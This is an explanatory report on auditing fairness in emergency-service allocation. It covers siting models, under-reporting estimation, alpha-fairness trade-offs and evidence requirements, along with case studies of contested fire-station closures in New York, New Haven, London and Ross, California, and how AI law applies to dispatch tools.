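Staten Island scores lowest on the study's measure, although it has the most fire stations per resident. It has nearly as many fire stations per square mile as Queens, where 95% of residents are well served. Its low score is probably due more to other services, since it has less than half as many ambulance and police stations per square mile as Queens.

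An audit based on fires per company could point to different boroughs. Chung and colleagues assumed that every station always has a crew free, and they did not count fires. If the rate of fires per person were the same across boroughs, a station in the Bronx would handle nearly twice as many fires as one on Staten Island. The real difference may well be larger, because Thomson found more fires per person in the busiest census tracts, which also had more poverty. The comparison is rough because a station can house more than one company, but it suggests that crews in the Bronx and Queens are more likely to be out at the next alarm.

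Even an auditor who cares only about travel time must decide how to add up the gains. Chung and colleagues found that doubling the density of stations cuts the median travel time by a factor of about 1.5, close to the 1.4 that the square-root law predicts. By their formula, one more fire station would shorten the typical drive by about 3.7 seconds on Staten Island and 1.5 seconds in the Bronx. But the Bronx has three times as many residents, so the total saving would be about 20% larger there. The researchers recommend building on Staten Island, which makes sense if the aim is to help the people with the longest drives. Maximizing the total saving would favor the Bronx, so the decision depends on the measure, as it did with Thomson's two maps of the fire company closures.

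The simulated drives are also much too fast because the model leaves out traffic. Actual average travel times in 2023 were about twice as long for fire engines and over three times as long for ambulances. A four-minute limit on actual travel time would therefore be far stricter, and many people in congested parts of Manhattan might no longer count as well served.

### Does the record of demand match need?

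A low number of reports can mean that there are few problems or that residents seldom report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2024) presents a way to tell these apart using requests to 311, the service many US cities run for non-emergency problems such as fallen trees.

The method relies on duplicates. Once one person has reported a fallen tree, the city knows that the tree is there, so the speed at which other people report it shows how readily residents report such problems. If neighbourhood *i* receives $m_i$ duplicate reports during a total of $t_i$ days after first reports, the estimated reporting rate is

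$$\hat\lambda_i = \frac{m_i}{t_i}$$

and the average delay before a first report is $1/\hat\lambda_i$. The analyst leaves the first report out of the count because every recorded problem has one by definition.

Suppose neighbourhoods A and B each report 100 fallen branches, and each branch stays in place for 5 days after the first report, for a total of 500 days in each neighbourhood. A's residents send 100 duplicate reports in that time and B's send 25. The reporting rates are therefore 0.2 and 0.05 per branch per day, so a first report would take an average of 5 days in A and 20 in B. If someone clears each unreported branch after 10 days, the city learns of about 86% of the branches in A but only 39% in B. The true totals are then about 116 and 254, so B has more than twice as many fallen branches as A, even though the city has recorded 100 in each.

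Liu, Bhandaram and Garg applied the method to New York and Chicago and found substantial differences in how quickly neighbourhoods reported similar problems. The method assumes that people keep reporting at the same rate after the first report. If residents can see online that someone has already reported a branch, they may not report it again, and the estimated reporting rate will be too low. The analyst also has to compare similar problems, because a tree across a road attracts more reports than one in a park.

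Duplicate emergency calls could help an auditor detect underreporting of fires visible from the street or crashes on busy roads. They are little use for a stroke at home, which usually leads to one call or none. For strokes, an auditor could instead compare ambulance records with hospital records and look for areas where many patients arrive by car.

Correcting the data will not always change the plan. In the two-town example, doubling the smaller town's weight to correct for missing calls would still leave the ambulance in the larger town if the county wanted the lowest average wait. An auditor who finds under-reporting should therefore rerun the model with corrected figures before concluding that the data caused a bad allocation.

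### How far does the answer move when the objective changes?

Let *U* be the set of results a city can achieve, where $u = (u_1, \ldots, u_n)$ lists the benefit to each of *n* groups. A plan with result *u* is on the Pareto frontier if no other result *v* in *U* satisfies

$$v_j \ge u_j \ \text{ for every group } j, \qquad v_j > u_j \ \text{ for at least one}$$

If a plan is not on the frontier, the city could help at least one group without hurting any other. To compare plans on the frontier, an auditor can use alpha-fairness, a family of objectives with one trade-off parameter, α:

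$$\max_{u \in U}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{u_j^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{u \in U}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log u_j \ \text{ if } \alpha = 1$$

At α = 0, the model maximizes total benefit. At α = 1, it gives the Nash solution, and as α grows further, the solution approaches maximin. The parameter serves much the same purpose as Rider's in New York's fire model.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis studied the cost of such choices in their 2011 paper *The Price of Fairness*. They defined the price as the share of the total benefit lost:

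$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\max_{u \in U} \sum_j u_j \;-\; \sum_j u_j^{\text{fair}}}{\max_{u \in U} \sum_j u_j}$$

Suppose a city has 100 extra crew-hours a week to divide between a dense district and a sparse one. Each hour lets crews reach four more calls on time in the dense district or one more in the sparse district.

| α | Crew-hours (dense / sparse) | Extra calls reached on time (dense / sparse) | Total | Price of fairness |
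|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 | 400 / 0 | 400 | 0% |
| ½ | 80 / 20 | 320 / 20 | 340 | 15% |
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 200 / 50 | 250 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 33 / 67 | 133 / 67 | 200 | 50% |
| Very large | 20 / 80 | 80 / 80 | 160 | 60% |

All five plans are on the Pareto frontier. If the city's actual plan reached 240 extra calls in the dense district and 20 in the sparse one, it would be below the frontier, because a 75/25 split of the hours would reach 300 and 25. The auditor could criticize that plan without taking a side on fairness, unless the plan served a goal that the model left out.

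The prices in the table also depend on the unit of comparison. If the dense district has four times as many residents as the sparse one, 80 extra calls in each district gives the sparse district four times as many per resident. If an auditor compared extra calls per resident instead, maximin would split the hours evenly, and its price would fall from 60% to 37.5%.

The 2011 paper also gives upper limits on the price of fairness. If each of $n$ groups could get the same maximum benefit when served alone, the price is at most $1 - (2\sqrt{n}-1)/n$ for the Nash solution and $1 - 4n/(n+1)^2$ for maximin. These limits are about 9% and 11% for two groups, and 47% and 67% for ten. (The prices in the example can exceed the two-group limits because the districts have different maximums.) The limits describe worst cases, and the price in a real city can be far lower. In one version of the Utrecht ambulance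 model, it was 2%.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extended the analysis to other values of α and suggested that managers could choose α once, as a long-term policy. In air traffic control, they doubted that competing airlines would accept a balance that changed from case to case. For a fire department, a fixed value would stop a chief from adjusting α until a favoured firehouse stayed open. But a value chosen from worst cases may suit a particular city badly, so officials should also see its results on local data before committing to it.

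### When the worst-off gain and the gap grows

An objective can improve while a reasonable measure of fairness gets worse. In *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations*, Gao, Iravani and Sinclair (2026) simulated a truck delivering supplies to several sites, where each site's demand is known only when the truck arrives. They measured each site's fill rate, the share of its demand that the truck met, and used two maximin objectives that aim to raise the lowest fill rate.

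As the supply on the truck rose from 10% to 60% of expected demand, both objectives steadily improved, but the average gap between the best- and worst-served sites grew to 25 percentage points. When supplies are very scarce, every site gets little, so the gap has to be small. With more supplies, the truck can meet all demand at some sites while others still go short.

The worst-served sites were worse off in the low-supply result, so it would be odd simply to call that result fairer. But a charity that had promised equal service would be breaking its promise even as its objective improved. An auditor should therefore report both the lowest result and the gap.

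The gap was much smaller, at most 7 points, when Gao and colleagues compared each site's average fill rate over many deliveries. They recommend using this average for regular food deliveries, where a site that gets less one week can get more the next, and judging each delivery separately for disaster relief. Most emergency calls are closer to disaster relief, because a good response next month does not make up for someone waiting too long today.

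### How much evidence a fairness claim needs

Even if everyone agrees on a measure, a city may lack enough data to show that it meets the standard. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how many observations an organization needs to identify the best policy that keeps the difference between groups within a set tolerance. When that tolerance is close to a value at which the best policy changes, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between them, so halving the distance quadruples the number of observations.

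The same arithmetic applies when an auditor compares two districts. Suppose a city promises that their average waits will differ by no more than a minute, and individual waits have a standard deviation of 6 minutes. If the true difference is 30 seconds, the auditor needs about 1,100 calls from each district to confirm with 95% confidence that the city is keeping its promise. If the true difference is 54 seconds, the auditor needs about 28,000 from each, which a rural district might not receive in a decade.

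Measures of the longest waits require even more data. In one of the simulations by Liu and colleagues, waits varied widely and a few were very long. Comparing the average of the worst 10% of waits took more than three times as many observations as comparing overall averages, although both measures led to the same policy and the same price of fairness. The long waits are often the ones that matter most, yet a city can have enough data to show that its averages are similar and too little to judge the worst cases. The auditor should then report the uncertainty and not pass the city just because there is no proof of a problem.

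The tolerance also has to be a number. Under Chicago's settlement, response times should not be "materially" different, so both sides can argue over whether any particular gap counts.

### Equal treatment or priority for the vulnerable

*Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of equity that audits often treat as one. Horizontal fairness means giving every location similar service, while vertical fairness means giving more weight to places where people would suffer most from losing it. The paper tests both in a simulation of a damaged power network with six broken lines, a 24-hour repair period and ten repair workers.

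The lowest-cost plan left one small area without power for 17 hours because other repairs restored more electricity. Costs include the estimated economic harm from lost power. The table compares this plan with plans based on horizontal fairness.

| Plan | Share of demand met at the worst-served location | Increase in cost | Loss of total power delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 29% | None | None |
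| α = 1 | 38% | 54% | 6.0% |
| α = 2 | 58% | 88% | 9.7% |
| Maximin | 58% | 52% | 5.8% |
| α = 2, with a 25% limit on extra cost | 42% | 9% | 1.0% |

A fairer plan is not always more expensive. Maximin helped the worst-served location as much as α = 2 did, at a much lower cost. The plan with the cost limit helped that location more than α = 1 did without one, and it delivered almost as much power as the lowest-cost plan. An auditor who tried only α = 0 and α = 1 would have concluded that a modest improvement was very expensive.

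The pattern arises partly because the fairness objective is based on the share of demand met at each location, while efficiency depends on the total power delivered. When Mao and colleagues gave every location the same demand, the price of fairness did not fall at any step as α increased.

To add vertical fairness, they gave each location a vulnerability score and minimized the largest weighted shortfall. They also required each location to keep a set fraction of the service it had under the horizontal plan. With α = 2 and a fraction between 75% and 90%, the model achieved the best possible result for both the worst-served location and the vulnerability-weighted measure. Without this requirement, the lowest-cost plan that was best for vulnerable locations left the worst-served location 36% below the level it could have had.

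The two aims can therefore be compatible, but the evidence comes from one small test network with randomly assigned vulnerability scores. In a real city, vulnerable people may be concentrated in the places hardest to reach, which would make the two aims conflict more. Someone would also have to decide whether vulnerability means age, illness, poverty or the lack of a car.

An auditor can calculate how each definition would affect every district, but cannot tell from the calculations which definition is right. No measure is neutral, so an auditor who picks a fairness metric is making a value judgement, like those planners express in welfare functions. Bertsimas and colleagues trace this use of welfare functions to the economists Bergson and Samuelson, who wrote in 1938 and 1947. In their air traffic example, US practice aims to divide scarce landing slots equitably among airlines. An auditor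 might find the system fair when comparing airlines, but find that people on crowded flights bore far more of the delay when comparing passengers.

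## Challenging an allocation: disclosure, consultation, courts and AI law

An audit can show that residents of a district wait too long for help, but they can do little with the finding unless someone is required to respond to it. Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to learn about, question and change an allocation or the rule behind it. It requires notice before the decision is final, access to the rule and its data, an alternative to compare with the official plan, and a body with the power to change the result.

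It also matters which decision people can challenge. In the two-town example, suppose a resident of B complains about waiting 20 minutes for the county's only ambulance. A reviewer would find that the crew left at once and drove straight there, and would dismiss the complaint. Every later complaint from B would fail in the same way, because the delay comes from basing the ambulance in A to keep the average wait as low as possible. Reviewing one response can show only whether the service followed its rule. To challenge the rule itself, residents need evidence about many calls, and they usually have to act while the city is setting a budget or adopting a plan.

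### New York's refusal to explain its models

In 2010 New York's mayor planned to close 20 fire companies, and the fire department was again using computer models to help choose them. Flood reports that the department's spokesman, Frank Gribbon, said it would not share the data behind the models or discuss how they worked. "The public doesn't understand," Gribbon said, and he thought discussing the facts would not convince anybody.

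Gribbon also said that the chiefs considered many criteria besides the models. This is sensible, since a model may leave out a nearby hospital or the quality of a particular crew. But residents then need to know both what the model recommended and why the chiefs departed from it, so that they can tell whether a firehouse stayed open because of a nearby hospital or because of the judge who lived in the area.

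Even partial disclosure can help people challenge an allocation. Thomson could criticize the department's 2011 list in detail only because the three measures behind the ranking were known.

### New Haven's search for an alternative

In December 1990 officials in New Haven, Connecticut, asked Arthur Swersey, a veteran of RAND's Fire Project, whether the city could close a fire company without much added risk. Swersey, Goldring and Geyer (1993) describe what followed in *Improving Fire Department Productivity*. All three took part, Earl Geyer as fire chief and the other two as the city's consultants.

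The consultants used RAND's firehouse siting model and chose Engine 9 for closure, which would save about $750,000 a year and add less than five seconds to the first engine's average travel time citywide. They warned that this average was misleading, since the closure would affect only the area closest to Engine 9. There, the first engine would arrive about 45 seconds later at about two serious fires a year, and the second engine would arrive later by about the same amount at roughly eight serious fires a year.

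Geyer instead proposed eliminating one of the city's four emergency medical units, along with a special unit for chemical spills and car wrecks. Residents identified less with these units than with their neighbourhood fire companies, so the cut would be easier politically. But each medical unit answered about 4,000 calls a year, three times as many as the busiest fire company. A queueing model later showed that losing one would add about 0.4 minutes to the average trip to a medical call, and more than 1.5 minutes in central areas with many urgent calls.

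His proposal made the consultants look at medical and fire crews together. The medical crews were trained firefighters who were busy about 15% of the time, while each fire company was busy less than 5% of the time. The consultants suggested pairing each medical crew with a fire company and removing two firefighters from the company. They estimated that this would save as much as closing two companies but lose only 60% as much fire protection as closing one.

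The city's board of finance approved the plan before the press had reported it. At public hearings in May 1991, the president of the firefighters' union argued against it. The union proposed closing a company instead, and one of its representatives privately suggested Truck 5. The consultants already knew from the siting model that closing Truck 5 would add about two minutes to the closest ladder truck's travel time in the surrounding area. They suspected that the representative chose it because many influential residents lived there and would press the city to reverse the cuts.

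The plan kept changing after the city approved it. Geyer added a fifth person to some teams so that three firefighters could still answer a fire while the medics were out. A training officer proposed equipping two outlying engine companies for medical calls. The final version took effect in September 1991 and saved $1.4 million a year without layoffs. The table shows the estimated average travel time to medical emergencies before and after the plan.

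| What the average covers | Before | After | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical calls | 2.80 min | 2.69 min | 7 seconds |
| Most urgent calls | 2.96 min | 2.66 min | 18 seconds |
| Cardiac emergencies | 3.01 min | 2.74 min | 16 seconds |
| All areas, weighted by size | 3.24 min | 2.65 min | 35 seconds |

Swersey and colleagues emphasize the last row, which is the most favorable. Travel times fell by one to two and a half minutes in outlying areas, which gained the most, but by only a few seconds for the average caller. Medical response still improved on all four measures, and in the areas that gained most, times recorded after the change were close to the predictions. The change also weakened fire protection somewhat, an effect the study did not convert into expected losses.

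New Haven found a better plan because the fire chief rejected the first one while there was still time to calculate another. The chief could propose an alternative directly to the official preparing the budget, an opportunity that residents near Engine 9 did not have.

### London's fire stations in the High Court

London published far more than New York had, but opponents still misunderstood the model's objective. The Fifth London Safety Plan was to close ten of the city's 112 fire stations, remove 14 of its 169 fire engines and cut 552 firefighters. Foskett (2013), in *London Boroughs v The Mayor*, reports that the average attendance time, or how long an engine takes to reach an incident, was expected to rise by 13 seconds to 5 minutes 33 seconds for the first engine and by 10 seconds to 6 minutes 32 seconds for the second.

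Most members of London's fire authority voted against the plan, but the mayor ordered the authority to adopt it. Seven inner London boroughs then asked the High Court to overturn the decision. Ingrid Richardson, who was housebound with severe Parkinson's disease and lived on the seventh floor of a tower block, joined them.

The boroughs argued that the plan neglected local dangers, such as high-rise buildings and large numbers of elderly or disabled residents. They blamed the location of the cuts on the brigade's targets of six minutes for the first engine and eight for the second, and on its "principle of equal entitlement". Under this principle, all Londoners are equally entitled to a fast response, however likely a fire is where they live.

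The fire commissioner replied that they had misunderstood the model. According to the Administrative Court's summary of the ruling, *London Borough of Islington and Others v The Mayor of London* (2013), the model minimized the total attendance time of first and second engines at serious incidents. It used five years of records and counted any incident other than a false alarm as serious if at least two engines attended. The brigade applied equal entitlement only afterwards, to judge whether the plan was acceptable. Mr Justice Foskett accepted this explanation, although he found the language of the consultation papers hard to follow.

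Seven councils with expert lawyers had therefore attacked an objective that the model did not use. The commissioner set out the real objective in a witness statement of more than 100 pages, after the consultation had ended and the mayor had decided. A sentence stating it plainly in the consultation papers could have moved the argument to the model's actual weaknesses. For instance, the model counted a minute's delay the same at every serious incident, whoever was in danger. The commissioner said that serious incidents tend to happen in the same places each year. That is a good reason to use past records for common fires but a weaker one for rare disasters, because a tower block with no serious fire in those five years added nothing to the total.

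The boroughs were also defending a concentration of fire stations in inner London that resulted from an older value choice. Until 2004, national standards called for two engines within five minutes in the highest-risk areas, but only one within 20 minutes in some of the lowest-risk ones. The categories reflected risk to property, and the commissioner noted that the top category covered shops, theatres and industry but did not mention housing.

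Foskett emphasized that he was not deciding whether the plan was right. To win, the boroughs had to show that the decision-makers had ignored something they had to consider, relied on something irrelevant, or made a decision that no reasonable authority could have made. He called the boroughs' approach utilitarian and the fire authority's egalitarian, and ruled that the commissioner could reasonably prefer the egalitarian one. He would have been concerned if equal entitlement had caused the brigade to ignore local risks, but he found that it had not. According to a case digest in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, he also rejected the claim that the mayor and the fire authority had breached their duty under equality law.

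The boroughs did not appeal, and the London Fire Brigade confirmed in *London fire judicial review ruling* (2013) that the closures would go ahead on 9 January 2014. MayorWatch reported that the losing councils were to pay City Hall £85,000.

Like the judge in New York's 1974 case, Foskett examined the process and left the objective to officials. That is defensible, since judges have no special skill in dividing fire engines between boroughs. But residents then have to persuade a body that can reconsider the plan itself before the dispute reaches court. In London the fire authority had that power, but the mayor overruled it.

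### The closed station in Ross, California

Opponents of a closure had much more influence in Ross, a small town north of San Francisco. The town council voted unanimously in 2021 to close the local fire station, which shut in July 2025. Firehouse's *Responses in Ross Valley, CA, Delayed by Station Closure* (2025) reports that a residents' group, Friends of Ross Firehouse, collected 329 signatures for a ballot measure to restore the station.

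The council published response times for the first four months after the closure. A fire engine arrived within 10 minutes 56 seconds of the 911 call in 90% of 38 incidents, and an ambulance arrived within 14 minutes 2 seconds in 90% of 36 incidents. When the fire chief removed four incidents outside the town limits, the engine figure fell to 9 minutes 34 seconds and the ambulance figure to 9 minutes 52 seconds. With so few incidents, the 90% figure depends on the four or five slowest responses, so leaving out a few can change it by minutes. The chief warned that four months of data were not authoritative.

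The engine figure without those incidents fits a 2019 forecast by consultants, who had found that the station's engine took 7 minutes 55 seconds and expected a closure to add about two minutes. But in meeting minutes published by the Ross Town Council (2026), a council member used 7 minutes 55 seconds as the old *ambulance* time and compared it with the new figure of 14 minutes. Publishing the numbers did not settle the dispute, partly because people used the same numbers to mean different things.

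The two sides also disagreed about costs. In January 2026 the residents' group presented a plan to renovate the station for about $11 million, backed by an architect, a builder's estimate and a former fire chief. The town had paid $85,000 for its own report, which estimated the one-time cost of the ballot measure at $25.6–37.5 million. The report priced a new station instead of the proposed renovation, so it was little help in judging whether renovation was good value. The residents' plan also had gaps. The police chief, whose officers would share the building, said nobody from the group had asked him what they needed. The council voted 3–2 to accept the report.

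The most serious obstacle may be the council's limited power, because residents could win a local vote for a fire station and still have no crew to staff it. Ross shares a regional fire department with neighbouring communities and pays about a fifth of its budget. A consultant told the council that leaving the department would need approval from a county boundary commission, and that staffing an independent station would cost far more. Under the cheaper of his two staffing options, the town's safety tax would have to rise from about $1,200 to $5,400 a year per property.

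The group agreed to postpone its ballot measure, and supporters and opponents of the closure formed a committee of eight. Minutes of the Ross Town Council (2026) from April show that the committee unanimously backed a new town centre with space for police, fire and paramedic services. The council chose that design in May. By June, however, it still had not decided on future fire service, and members were arguing over whether to hire an architect before settling the project's scope and cost (Ross Town Council, 2026). Firehouse's *Reopening of Ross, CA, Fire Station Among Top Issues in Upcoming Election* (2026) lists reopening the station among the main issues in the town's November election.

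### What AI law covers

AI laws could give people rights that the residents in these cases lacked, but the laws are better suited to challenging a dispatch decision than to challenging the objective of a siting model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate emergency calls, dispatch police, fire or medical crews, or decide which calls get priority. A tool like Seattle's, which picks out callers for a nurse line, would probably count as high-risk if a European city used it. A supplier can avoid the high-risk label by showing that its tool does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk.

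The Act divides the duties between the supplier and the service that uses the system. Suppliers must manage risks, check their data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the service to assign trained staff to oversee it. Article 27 requires public bodies, before they first use the system, to assess its effects on fundamental rights, including which groups it could harm and how people can complain. Article 86 gives someone seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

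A caller could use Article 86 of the EU AI Act to ask why an ambulance did not come at once. The service might answer that its system classed the call as non-urgent, which would help the caller challenge the decision if the system had recorded the symptoms incorrectly. But the article does not require the service to justify the priorities behind all its decisions. The Article 27 assessment comes closer to examining those priorities, because it has to consider whole groups of people.

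A model that only chooses station sites is probably outside these rules. The high-risk list includes calls and dispatch but not station locations, and ordinary optimization may not meet the Act's definition of AI. A program that moves idle ambulances between towns is harder to classify, because it affects who gets help quickly without assigning a crew to a particular call. The law could therefore impose strict duties on dispatch software but none on a siting model, even though station sites affect how far ambulances must travel.

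The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for the listed uses until as late as 2 December 2027, so anyone relying on them should check which date is in force. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

US federal rules cover fewer of these services. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, sets requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, keep people in charge and offer a way to appeal, but the memorandum does not bind city fire departments or county ambulance services. There is also no federal or Californian minimum for fire service, as the consultant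 told the Ross Town Council.

In the UK, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments, and some of the public bodies attached to them, to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Each record describes what the tool is for, how it works, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. Publishing these records is optional for local fire services. A record does not give anyone the right to change a decision, but if one had stated the objective of London's siting model, the boroughs might have avoided their mistake.

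### Gaming, influence and delay

Officials sometimes worry that people will exploit a published rule, but the risk depends on the tool. If callers knew exactly which words brought an ambulance fastest, some would use them, and burglars could use the next day's patrol map. But hardly anyone would set serious fires to keep a fire station open. A city could therefore publish its siting model in full, release patrol maps after each shift, and show the details of its call-sorting software only to an independent auditor. In England, the people who altered ambulance response times were staff who already knew the target, and outside inspectors exposed them.

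A stronger objection is that consultation favours organized neighbourhoods. Ross residents could call on architects, property developers and a former fire chief, which few poor districts could do. If officials respond mainly to the best presentation, consultation may move the cuts to neighbourhoods that cannot make a good one.

Secrecy does not solve this problem, because officials can also favour influential areas in private, as Chapman's account of New York's skipped closures suggests. A city would do better to publish the model's first recommendation, every later change and the reason for each. It could also pay for an analyst to help the districts that stand to lose service. Ross's $85,000 report is probably a more realistic guide to the cost than New Haven's $3,000 study, for which the consultants worked almost for free.

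Delay can also lead to deaths, particularly when a challenge holds up a better plan. If it holds up a closure, the crews keep answering calls during the dispute, but the city loses savings that it might have spent on something more useful. Challenges need not take long. The London boroughs' claim reached the court on 3 October 2013, the judge ruled on 20 December, and the closures went ahead on the planned date. In Ross the station closed before residents could vote on restoring it, so responses remain slower while the dispute continues. Cities should therefore hear challenges to a closure before it happens and set a firm deadline for a decision.

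A caller who thinks software has wrongly assessed an emergency needs immediate access to a person who can overrule it. There is no time for a hearing while a patient waits for an ambulance, but the service can explain the assessment later.
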